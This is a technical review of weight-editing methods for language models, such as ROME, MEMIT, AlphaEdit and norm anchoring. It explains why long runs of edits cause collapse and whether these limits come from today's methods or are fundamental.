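# Limits of editing a neural network's weights: which come from today's tools and which are fundamental

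## What weight editing is and how to tell a contingent limit from a fundamental one

Weight editing means computing a targeted change to some of a trained neural network's weights, meant to alter a chosen fact or behaviour and leave the rest as it was. The usual alternative is retraining, in which an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights using a body of data. Retraining a large language model to correct one outdated fact costs far too much, which is why researchers took up editing. Edits are known to disturb unrelated answers, they often fail to carry over to what follows from the edited fact, and long runs of them can break the model. Whether these failures come from today's tools or from neural networks themselves depends on how an edit works and on what people mean by "fundamental".

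### Weights, activations and a layer that works like a memory

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. The calculation runs in stages, called layers. Most of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying a vector (a list of activations) by a matrix (a grid of weights) to get a new vector.

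Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through its layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple function that sets many of the resulting numbers to zero or close to it, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

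Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to interpret this. Each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds when the incoming vector points in a similar direction. The corresponding row of the second matrix is that key's value, and the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. To test the idea, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to study the 25 stretches of text that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled key. One key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

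Each entry in this memory works in combination with many others, though. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value.

### The one-fact edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) turned this reading into an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treated the second feed-forward matrix, W, as the whole key-value store. In its usage, which later editing work shares, the key k is the vector W receives while the model processes a subject such as "Space Needle", and the value is the vector it returns, Wk. The method doesn't require a transformer, because any matrix can map a set of keys to a set of values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, a language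 model with a different design.

To choose a layer to edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. They then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured the probability again. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, raised the average to 15 per cent, and further tests pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

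The edit itself is a problem in least squares. The new matrix W′ must return a chosen new value v for the key k exactly, and it should change the outputs for all other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the sum of the outer products kᵢkᵢᵀ of the keys to be preserved. The derivation is short. Write K for the matrix of existing keys and V for their values. If W is already the best fit, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement W′k = v through a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so the change to the matrix is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the requirement W′k = v then fixes Λ. The result is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. It can alter every entry of W, but only in one pattern.

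The factor v − Wk is the gap between the value the model should return and the one it returns now. C describes which directions ordinary keys use and how heavily, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the edit towards directions that other text seldom uses. The edit still changes the output for some other keys, and these unintended changes are called interference. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, a key of the same length as k and at 60 degrees to it gets half of the change meant for k.

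C is also only an estimate of what needs protecting. Meng and colleagues computed it from 100,000 keys, sampled at every kind of token in random Wikipedia articles, so knowledge that barely features in the sample gets little protection. And C must have an inverse. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that ROME implanted facts from one test set 99 per cent of the time in the model GPT-NeoX-20B but only 22 per cent in OPT-13B, and traced the failure to a matrix that the method could not invert.

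To change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris in GPT-2 XL, the editor first feeds the model several short texts that end in "Space Needle". It records the vector entering W in layer 18 at the last token of the name and averages these vectors to get k. To find v, it keeps all the weights fixed and treats the output of the feed-forward part at that token as a free vector. It adjusts this vector by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The formula then writes k and v into W. The procedure takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

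An edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Four measures of an edit

Yao and colleagues set out the measures that most of the field uses.

- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the very question edited.
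- **Generality** (they write "generalization") is the share of rephrased versions of the question that get the new answer.
- **Locality** is how far answers to unrelated questions stay as they were.
- **Portability** is how far the edit reaches what follows from it.

Their example of portability is an edit that changes the university of the software engineer Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model should then also place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, ROME scored 99 per cent on reliability but about 51 per cent on questions like where Humphrey lived as a student, which are one step removed from the edited fact. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights scored only 55 per cent on those questions, so part of the shortfall may come from how the model reasons from any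 new fact, whether it is in the weights or the prompt.

Locality scores are easy to misread because studies compute them in two ways. Yao and colleagues count how often the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one, so an untouched model would score 100. Meng and colleagues count how often the edited model favours the true answer for neighbouring subjects, or gets an unrelated fact right, and an untouched model already fails many of those questions. The second kind of score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the unedited model's score on the same test. Two studies report scores for both the edited and unedited models. The later one, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), applied long runs of successive edits to Llama-3, a model with eight billion weights. CounterFact and zsRE are collections of test facts.

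| Study and edit | Test | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, one edit with ROME | CounterFact | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| Meng and colleagues, one edit by plain fine-tuning | CounterFact | 78.1 | 40.4 |
| Meng and colleagues, one edit with ROME | zsRE | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, long run of edits | CounterFact | 89.8 | 60.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, long run of edits | zsRE | 32.1 | 32.2 |

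Although 60.4 is the higher score, it reflects a loss of 29 points, while 32.2 reflects no loss at all. The zsRE result is still weak reassurance, because its unrelated facts come from a large random pool. Meng and colleagues warn that damage falls mostly on close neighbours of the edited subject, which CounterFact selects on purpose.

Edits aimed at a skill, such as solving equations, need a broader check for collateral damage. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests how well language models edit other networks, measures this damage as the drop in scores on held-out benchmarks. It counts any gain as zero so that an accidental gain on one benchmark can't hide a loss on another.

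### Where editing shades into retraining

Retraining starts from examples. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error on those examples, and behaviour outside them depends on luck or more data. An editor, which may be an algorithm, a person or an AI system, starts from a requirement that one thing change and the rest stay the same, and tries to compute a change to the weights that does both. The table shows why preserving the rest matters. Plain fine-tuning, which is retraining on the single new statement, implanted CounterFact facts as reliably as ROME did but badly damaged the answers for neighbouring subjects.

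The line between weight editing and fine-tuning is blurry. ROME uses gradient descent to find the vector v, and only then changes the weights, using a formula. Meng and colleagues also tested a halfway case, fine-tuning that let no weight change by more than 0.0005. It kept the neighbour score at 70.3, but the new fact carried over to only 49 per cent of rephrasings, compared with 96 per cent for ROME. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system over its training data. This works because each training example adds an error signal times an input vector to the weight matrix, which is a rank-one change like ROME's.

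Some editors use no gradients. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, inspected and rewrote the weights of a far smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could query the small model 50 times per search, to sample answers or to read activations. In one search it changed 1,023 numbers in a single column of one matrix, and the small model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent. Two further searches changed over a million numbers each and gained 5 and 27 points. This is editing by any definition, yet Astra depended on graded practice questions much as retraining does. An edit is therefore defined by its explicit target and the requirement that everything else stay unchanged, rather than by the mathematics of the update.

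### What would have to change?

We can sort the limits on editing by what would have to change for each one to go away. That may be the editing procedure, the trained network, the architecture, or the information and computation available to the editor.

If a better editing procedure can overcome a limit without changing the starting weights, the limit comes from the method. Liu and colleagues found one such limit. Over many edits, the new values and the edited matrix make each other larger until the model collapses. When they rescaled each new value to a fixed length before writing it in, a model with the same starting weights took more than four times as many edits before it degraded. The 29-point loss on CounterFact remained after this change, which does not show whether that loss is contingent or fundamental.

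A limit of the present weights applies to a particular trained network but would not apply if that network were re-encoded, enlarged or trained differently. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure of long editing runs to overlap between the directions in which a network stores different facts. The paper's interference term is zero in a network without this overlap. Retraining can escape this kind of limit, and an editor that can set every weight could too, in principle, because it could produce any network that retraining could reach. The limit applies to edits that leave most of the old encoding in place, which are the edits people want.

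A limit of the architecture holds for every setting of the weights at a given size and depth, so even retraining can't remove it. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to prove that accuracy in long chains of reasoning has such a limit, which depends only on the number of layers and their width. If the proof is sound, no edit can raise accuracy above that limit.

Finally, a good edit may exist, but the editor may be unable to find it or to confirm that it works. In six of the 16 searches that Hu, Tang and colleagues ran, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that its candidate changes helped. One candidate for the larger Qwen3.5-9B gained almost 30 points on practice mathematics questions but lost 0.35 on the held-out test. This is a limit of information and computation. More test questions and computing power would ease it, though some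 of it may remain however much of either is available.

"Fundamental" can refer to any of these except a limit of the method, and authors use it differently. Hu, Cao and colleagues call overlapping storage the "fundamental reason" that long editing runs fail. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) use "fundamental limitations" to mean the geometry of a trained model's activations, where the signal in some directions is so weak that a small edit can overwhelm it. Both claims are about the present weights. Guo's fundamental limits include one that no training can change, which is a much stronger claim.

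One working method is enough to show that a limit is contingent. Showing that a limit is fundamental takes an argument that covers every possible editor, because no number of failed methods rules out one that works. Ren and colleagues tested many methods and found damage from all those that change the model's own weights, but their theorem shows only that any part of an edit that falls in a faint direction will be relatively large there. They state that they do not assume edits concentrate in such directions. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an editor could avoid those directions, and it would not apply to one that did.

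## Why models collapse after many edits

A single careful edit does little harm, but a long run of them can leave a language model unable to answer anything. Sequential editing applies edits one after another, while batch editing solves for a whole set together. Anyone who maintains a model in use needs sequential editing, because corrections turn up over months and can't be collected in advance.

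### How many edits a model has survived

ROME breaks down soonest. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports a small test in which ROME edited GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. By the 25th edit, the model had lost every earlier edit and every unrelated answer in the test. GPT-J failed the same way. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers, kept a perfect score in the same short test on GPT-J.

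MEMIT also fails over longer runs. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which both methods ruined a model's general abilities within a few hundred edits. It reports that AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each edit to directions that don't affect protected facts, reached 3,000 edits.

These counts depend on how the edits are grouped. AlphaEdit's 3,000 edits were made in batches of 100. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited an eight-billion-weight Llama-3 model one fact at a time, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after about 2,000 edits. When they solved for all the facts in one batch, the model still worked with 10,000 of them. Its weights could evidently hold that many changes, so the failures must come from how successive edits combine.

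The clearest symptom is a rise in the edited matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues saw the norm rise to twice its original value under AlphaEdit and to more than ten times that value under MEMIT. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger rise in one layer of GPT-J, from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits. The sum of the weights' absolute values rose less than sixfold in that run, so a small share of the entries must account for most of the norm's growth.

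An oversized matrix harms the model because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, and a very large output from one layer outweighs the others. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edited layers can override the rest of the network, which preserves the new facts but makes the model lose abilities that depend on the other layers.

### How each edit enlarges the next

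The simplest version of ROME's formula, with C equal to the identity matrix, shows where the growth comes from. The edit is then

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where ‖k‖ is the length of the key. This removes what the matrix used to return for inputs along k and puts v in its place. Inputs perpendicular to k get the same output as before. The squared norm therefore loses the contribution of the old value and gains that of the new one, which gives the recursion that Liu, Zhu and colleagues derive in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*:

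‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖vₙ‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁kₙ‖²) / ‖kₙ‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the value it replaces. It usually is, because the editor starts from the layer's current output and adds a correction until the model gives the new answer.

If the correction always had the same length, the growth would be slow. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both the old and the new values rise roughly in proportion to the squared norm of the matrix, and that the new values rise faster. Write a for the slope of the new values, b for the slope of the old ones and K for a typical value of 1/‖k‖². Leaving out constant terms, the recursion becomes

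‖Wₙ‖² ≈ [1 + K(a − b)] ‖Wₙ₋₁‖²

Since a is larger than b, each edit multiplies the squared norm by a number above one, so the growth compounds. With a factor of 1.001, for example, the squared norm would grow 2.7-fold over 1,000 edits and about 22,000-fold over 10,000.

One likely reason for the longer corrections is that transformers rescale activation vectors before later layers use them. As a vector grows, a correction of fixed length has less effect after rescaling, so the editor has to make a longer correction to get the same answer.

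The exponential law is based on measured slopes and may not hold indefinitely. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that for MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line, as the law requires. But over a longer run on GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues found that growth slowed. The norms rose 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold in the next 8,000.

Editing methods also make their new values stronger than necessary. Gupta and colleagues found that an unedited Llama-3-8B gave facts it had learned in training an average probability of 49 per cent. After editing with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches, it gave the new facts 99 per cent. The researchers then stopped the search for v as soon as the new answer became the most probable one in every context used for the search. This change raised AlphaEdit's success rate after 10,000 edits from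 72.7 to 88.4 per cent and cut the time per edit by 63 per cent. Early stopping alone also delayed the decline in general abilities but did not prevent it.

### Fixing the length of the new value

Norm anchoring, the remedy that Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose, takes one line of code. Before writing v into the matrix, the editor replaces it with

v ← τv / ‖v‖

where τ is the typical length of new values in the unedited model, estimated from some trial edits. The direction of v stays the same. The new value now adds a constant amount to the squared norm, while the old value that it replaces still gets longer as the matrix grows. The recursion becomes

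‖Wₙ‖² ≈ (1 − Kb) ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + constant

and the norm settles at a finite level, where old and new values have the same average length. Earlier safeguards limited the size of each change to the matrix. That does not break the loop, because many small changes can still add up to ever longer values.

Norm anchoring delayed breakdown fourfold and raised the average success rate from 51.9 to 89.3 per cent across the models, datasets and editors tested. The longest runs made 19,086 edits on zsRE and 20,877 on CounterFact, one at a time. Norm anchoring was the only method in the comparison without a clear breakdown.

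A success rate near 50 on CounterFact means a ruined model, because the test measures whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and guessing scores 50. Plain MEMIT on Llama-3 ended with 51.0 on the edited questions and 49.1 on neighbouring facts. On zsRE, where the model must produce the answer itself, it scored 0.95 out of 100.

The comparison also covered UltraEdit, a recent method from outside ROME's family. On Llama-3, UltraEdit reached 60.1 per cent success on CounterFact and 77.6 on zsRE, against 98.0 and 93.2 for norm anchoring. Its zsRE scores on Qwen2.5 and GPT-J are doubtful because the paper prints identical averages for the two models, probably through a copying error. How badly an editor fails depends partly on the model. AlphaEdit did much better on Qwen2.5 than on Llama-3, and its 97.3 per cent on zsRE with Qwen2.5 was slightly higher than norm anchoring's 96.8.

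### Making a sequence equal to a batch

Batch editing works for 10,000 facts, so Liu, Liu and colleagues looked for a sequential update that gives the same result at every step as editing all the facts so far in one batch.

For each fact, the editor records a key kᵢ and a residual rᵢ, which is the value the matrix should return for that key minus the value the original matrix W₀ returns. The batch solution adds Δ = BA⁻¹ to W₀, where B is the sum of rᵢkᵢᵀ over the edited facts, and A is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the same facts plus a multiple of the C in ROME's formula. That multiple sets how strongly the editor protects old knowledge.

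A and B are running totals, so a new fact adds one term to each. Write Δₜ₋₁ for the change after the previous edit. Then Bₜ = Δₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ, and Aₜ₋₁ = Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ. Substituting the second equation into the first and multiplying by the inverse of Aₜ gives

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

The term Δₜ₋₁kₜ is the change earlier edits have already made to the output for the new key. Subtracting it keeps the editor from making the same change twice.

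Liu, Liu and colleagues compare this update with two older families of editor. Plain MEMIT does not account for earlier edits. AlphaEdit and similar methods add the keys of earlier edits to the protected set but, as the paper formulates them, leave out the subtraction. For each family, they prove an upper bound on how far the norm can rise after t edits. To show that the bounds are tight, they take a matrix with a single entry and repeatedly request that its output be raised by r. The last column of the table gives the results for that case.

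| Type of editor | Bound on growth after t edits | Total change after 1,000 identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | proportional to t | 500r |
| Protects the keys of earlier edits | proportional to 1 + log t | 6.5r |
| Matches the batch solution | constant | just under r |

Each of the 1,000 requests specifies the same total change, r. An editor that doesn't account for earlier edits produces a change of 500 times r, while the batch-equivalent editor produces almost exactly r.

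The linear bound for MEMIT assumes that keys and residuals stay below a fixed length, but in the feedback loop described in the norm-anchor study, the residuals lengthen as the matrix grows. If every edit adds an amount proportional to the current norm, instead of a fixed amount, growth becomes exponential. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on keys and residuals can rise with the weights, and they use this to explain the explosive growth near collapse. Their experiments show that the logarithmic bound is fragile for the same reason, since the weights suddenly grew at around 6,000 edits under a version of MEMIT that protected earlier keys.

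The batch-equivalent editor avoids this problem by measuring every residual against the original weights, so later edits can't lengthen it. This breaks the same loop as norm anchoring, but at an earlier point.

In Qwen3-8B, this editor's success rate was 98.8 per cent after 1,000 CounterFact edits and still 91.3 per cent after 10,000. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, went from 72.5 to 70.5. All the general-ability scores in the paper move in steps of half a point, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions. If so, the two-point fall is a difference of only four questions, too few to tell from chance.

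A constant bound limits how large the norm can get but still allows it to grow, and the norm kept rising, though more and more slowly. In the first edited layer, it rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, while the gain per thousand edits shrank from seven to three.

The method requires a copy of the original weights, which takes about 0.2 gigabytes for each edited layer of Llama-3-8B. It matches batch editing exactly only when it edits one layer, or several layers independently. MEMIT normally edits several layers in a chain, so a change to one layer alters the keys and residuals of the next. In that setting, a version that computed its target values from the original weights reached 89.7 per cent success on CounterFact, compared with 92.1 per cent for batch editing.

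Rounding errors also make edits fail. The implementation that needs the least compute updates the inverse of A a little at each step, and after 10,000 edits its success rate was 81.2 per cent instead of 91.3. Recomputing the change from the original weights each time removed the gap, so rounding errors accounted for all of it.

### The case that the damage is geometric

Ren and colleagues blame the faint directions in a model's activations. To find them, they collect the activations of one layer for n inputs, subtract the average, and break what remains into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. Let σₖ be the singular value that measures this variation in direction k. The typical signal there has size σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the activations by cₖ in that direction, the shift relative to the signal is

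Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

For example, a shift of 0.01 is a thousandth of a signal of size 10 but ten times a signal of size 0.001. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 4,922 and the smallest was 0.0000385. A single edit often raised Rₖ above one in many directions, meaning the change was larger than the original signal.

If repeated edits all push the same way, T edits produce T times the relative shift of one. Ren and colleagues also found that the faint directions themselves drift over a long run of edits, so they expect the real damage to be worse than this calculation implies.

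The formula is sound, but it measures relative size, and a large relative change to a very faint signal may not affect what the model does. Ren and colleagues note that a high Rₖ is a structural risk and does not by itself imply failure. The smallest singular values may also not be real signals, because they are about a hundred million times smaller than the largest, and 32-bit arithmetic can't resolve that ratio.

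To connect Rₖ with behaviour, they tested whether its median rose as editing scores fell. A correlation of −1 would mean the two always move in opposite directions.

| Editor | Correlation with reliability | Correlation with locality | Correlation with portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations for ROME and MEMIT are statistically significant, but none for AlphaEdit are. The reported p-values correspond to only nine measurements per editor. ROME and MEMIT are also the editors most prone to runaway growth, which would raise Rₖ in every direction and damage the model at the same time, so the strong correlations fit the feedback loop just as well as they fit the geometric account.

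Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which directions matter. They decomposed the weight matrices instead of the activations, again into directions ordered by strength. Keeping only the strongest 5 per cent of components preserved about 63 per cent of Llama-3-8B's performance on a set of language-understanding tasks. Adding random noise to the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, but noise of the same overall size had little effect in the weakest.

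They also followed 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, and by round 20 the model had collapsed and its strongest directions had turned almost at right angles to their original positions. This drift may not have caused the collapse, because the main measure of drift fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already declining.

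Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that touches the strongest directions, so only the weaker ones carry the new facts. After 10,000 MEMIT edits on Llama-3, REVIVE raised success on zsRE from 0.08 to 83.5 per cent. If edits did the most damage in weak directions, confining them there should have made the results worse. This does not refute the theorem of Ren and colleagues, because the two studies decompose different things, but it weakens the case that their theorem explains why whole models collapse.

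REVIVE doesn't show whether size or direction is the main cause, because it also stops the runaway growth. In GPT-J, the norm reached 20,947 under plain MEMIT but stayed at 163 with REVIVE. Norm anchoring, however, prevents the collapse without changing the direction of any new value. Together, the experiments suggest that runaway growth is the main cause, and that the worst damage occurs where the growth disturbs the strongest directions of the weights.

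### A benchmark that weight editors lose

Ren and colleagues also ran a demanding practical comparison. Many studies check only whether an edited model gives the right next word when prompted with the start of the answer. They let each model write a full answer and had another language model judge its meaning. After all the zsRE edits, ROME and most other weight editors scored close to zero on everything. AlphaEdit held up best, with these scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

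- 69.49 for reliability
- 55.50 for generality
- 8.38 for locality
- 8.58 for portability

A retrieval baseline called SCR, which looks up new facts in an outside store and puts them in the prompt, beat every weight editor.

The low portability score is not a result of collapse. Readers can check this in the paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, because those figures cover single edits as well as long runs.

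| Model and method | Reliability | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, long run | 46.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, long run | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit's portability was already 8.9 with single edits, so accumulation doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The long run of edits did reduce locality, to about half the unedited score. Singh found a similar gap with single edits on RippleEdits, which tests whether a model also picks up the consequences of an edit. He restored the original weights after every AlphaEdit edit, yet AlphaEdit scored 0.17 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.44 for retrieval.

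The paper's own results also include an exception to its claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. After 100 edits, ROME had reduced the reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics almost to zero, but AlphaEdit had left it close to its original level and slightly improved it on some tests.

Retrieval did better than the weight editors tested in the benchmark, but the benchmark did not include norm anchoring, REVIVE or the batch-equivalent editor, so it is unclear how much these fixes would narrow the gap. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that better-regularised weight editing may still work.

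### The decline that remains

The sudden collapse is a limit of the editing method. Several research groups started from the same trained weights that had failed under MEMIT, changed only the editing procedure, and got models that still worked after 10,000 edits or more. No one yet knows how far this result extends beyond about 20,000 edits, or to models much larger than those in most of these tests, which had six to eight billion weights.

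A slower loss remains, and it is clearest in facts close to the edited ones. The next table gives CounterFact scores after long runs of edits. The norm anchoring scores come from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues. NSE is another sequential editor. The last column gives the points lost on neighbouring facts compared with the unedited model.

| Editor and model | Success | Rephrased questions | Neighbouring facts | Points lost |
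|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm anchoring, Llama-3 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 29 |
| Norm anchoring, GPT-J | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 23 |
| Norm anchoring, Qwen2.5 | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 13 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, Llama-3 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 | 28 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, GPT-J | 97.6 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 17 |
| NSE, Llama-3 | 77.6 | 44.4 | 86.1 | 4 |
| NSE with REVIVE, Llama-3 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 65.7 | 24 |

Llama-3 still loses 28 or 29 points with either of two unrelated remedies. The losses are smallest where edits carry over least to rephrased questions. This looks like a trade-off, because an edit that works for every wording of a question also tends to affect neighbouring questions. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about NSE, that an editor can score well on neighbouring facts simply because some of its edits fail.

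The loss looks much smaller under a stricter measure. Liu, Liu and colleagues counted a neighbouring question only if the model's top choice was the correct answer. After 10,000 edits with a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit, Llama-3 scored 20.8, compared with 21.6 for methods that don't change its weights. The preference test in the table also counts facts that the model barely knows, so the remaining damage may be mostly to those facts, although the two results come from different editors.

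Part of the slow decline in edit success also comes from the method. Making the edits in sequence does not cause the fall from 98.8 to 91.3 per cent in Qwen3-8B, because solving for them all in one batch gives the same score. But the batch solution is optimal only for one particular objective, which balances new facts against old ones. In the tests with chained layers, Liu, Liu and colleagues recomputed each target value from the current model instead of the original one. On zsRE, this raised success after 10,000 edits to 98.3 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the batch, with no loss of locality.

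The choice of layer may also matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) as part of the evidence that editing deeper layers can work better than editing the early feed-forward layers that MEMIT changes.

None of these adjustments has yet produced an editor that can add thousands of new facts, have the model recall them under nearly every rephrasing, and leave neighbouring facts unchanged. Whether such an editor is possible for a given set of trained weights depends on how separately the network stores those facts.

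## Facts and skills spread over many weights

To change a fact, an editing method has to identify which weights to change and which other facts should change too. Both are hard to identify because a network spreads what it has learned across many layers and stores related facts as separate associations.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues chose a layer to edit by causal tracing, their name for adding noise to a subject and then restoring the original activations one place at a time. For the activation at one token and one layer, the tracing effect is

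p(right answer | noised subject, activation restored) − p(right answer | noised subject)

In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle is, and adding noise cuts this to 0.001. If restoring one activation brings most of the probability back, that activation carries information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing only by averaging over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) checked whether the two agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. ROME and MEMIT write to layers 4 to 9 of this model, but many facts had their largest tracing effect elsewhere, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured how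 far each edit moved the probability of the new answer towards 1.

The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well edits there worked, though it should have if the fact's location mattered. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

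Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The failure at the last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7 per cent. But the researchers found similar results with other editors, measures of success and test facts. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance. It did best on an artificial task that closely resembled tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer for a noised subject.

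Hase, Bansal and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Since the layers' outputs add up, a strong addition at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. The researchers admit that this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers damages it badly, which implies that where information enters should matter. They tested only short English statements and models with up to six billion weights.

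An editing method can change a model's answer without finding where the model stores the old one. But the old association may remain in the weights, where a different question can still trigger it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Causal tracing locates information in activations, but editing changes weights. Parameter decomposition studies the weights directly by splitting them into components that each do one job. It assumes that a network uses only some of these components on any one input, so researchers can identify them by finding which ones the network needs for each input.

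*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all the network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of components. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then keeps the k components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. To keep the components simple, training also penalizes the total rank of the matrices in these k components. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns it contains.

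Each of these components is as large as the whole network, so the method needs too much memory for big models. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction, v꜀, and writes to another, u꜀. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each piece by a random factor between its importance and 1, and trains the pieces so that the output stays the same. The less important a piece is, the more the method can weaken it, and it can remove a piece with importance 0 entirely.

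Researchers tried both methods mainly on toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way. Their training objective has five terms:

- the change in output when random factors weaken the less important pieces
- the change in output when an adversary chooses those factors to do the most damage
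- a penalty on total importance, so that each input needs few pieces
- a penalty on pieces that many inputs need, which discourages one piece from doing several jobs
- a penalty on whatever part of the weights the pieces fail to capture.

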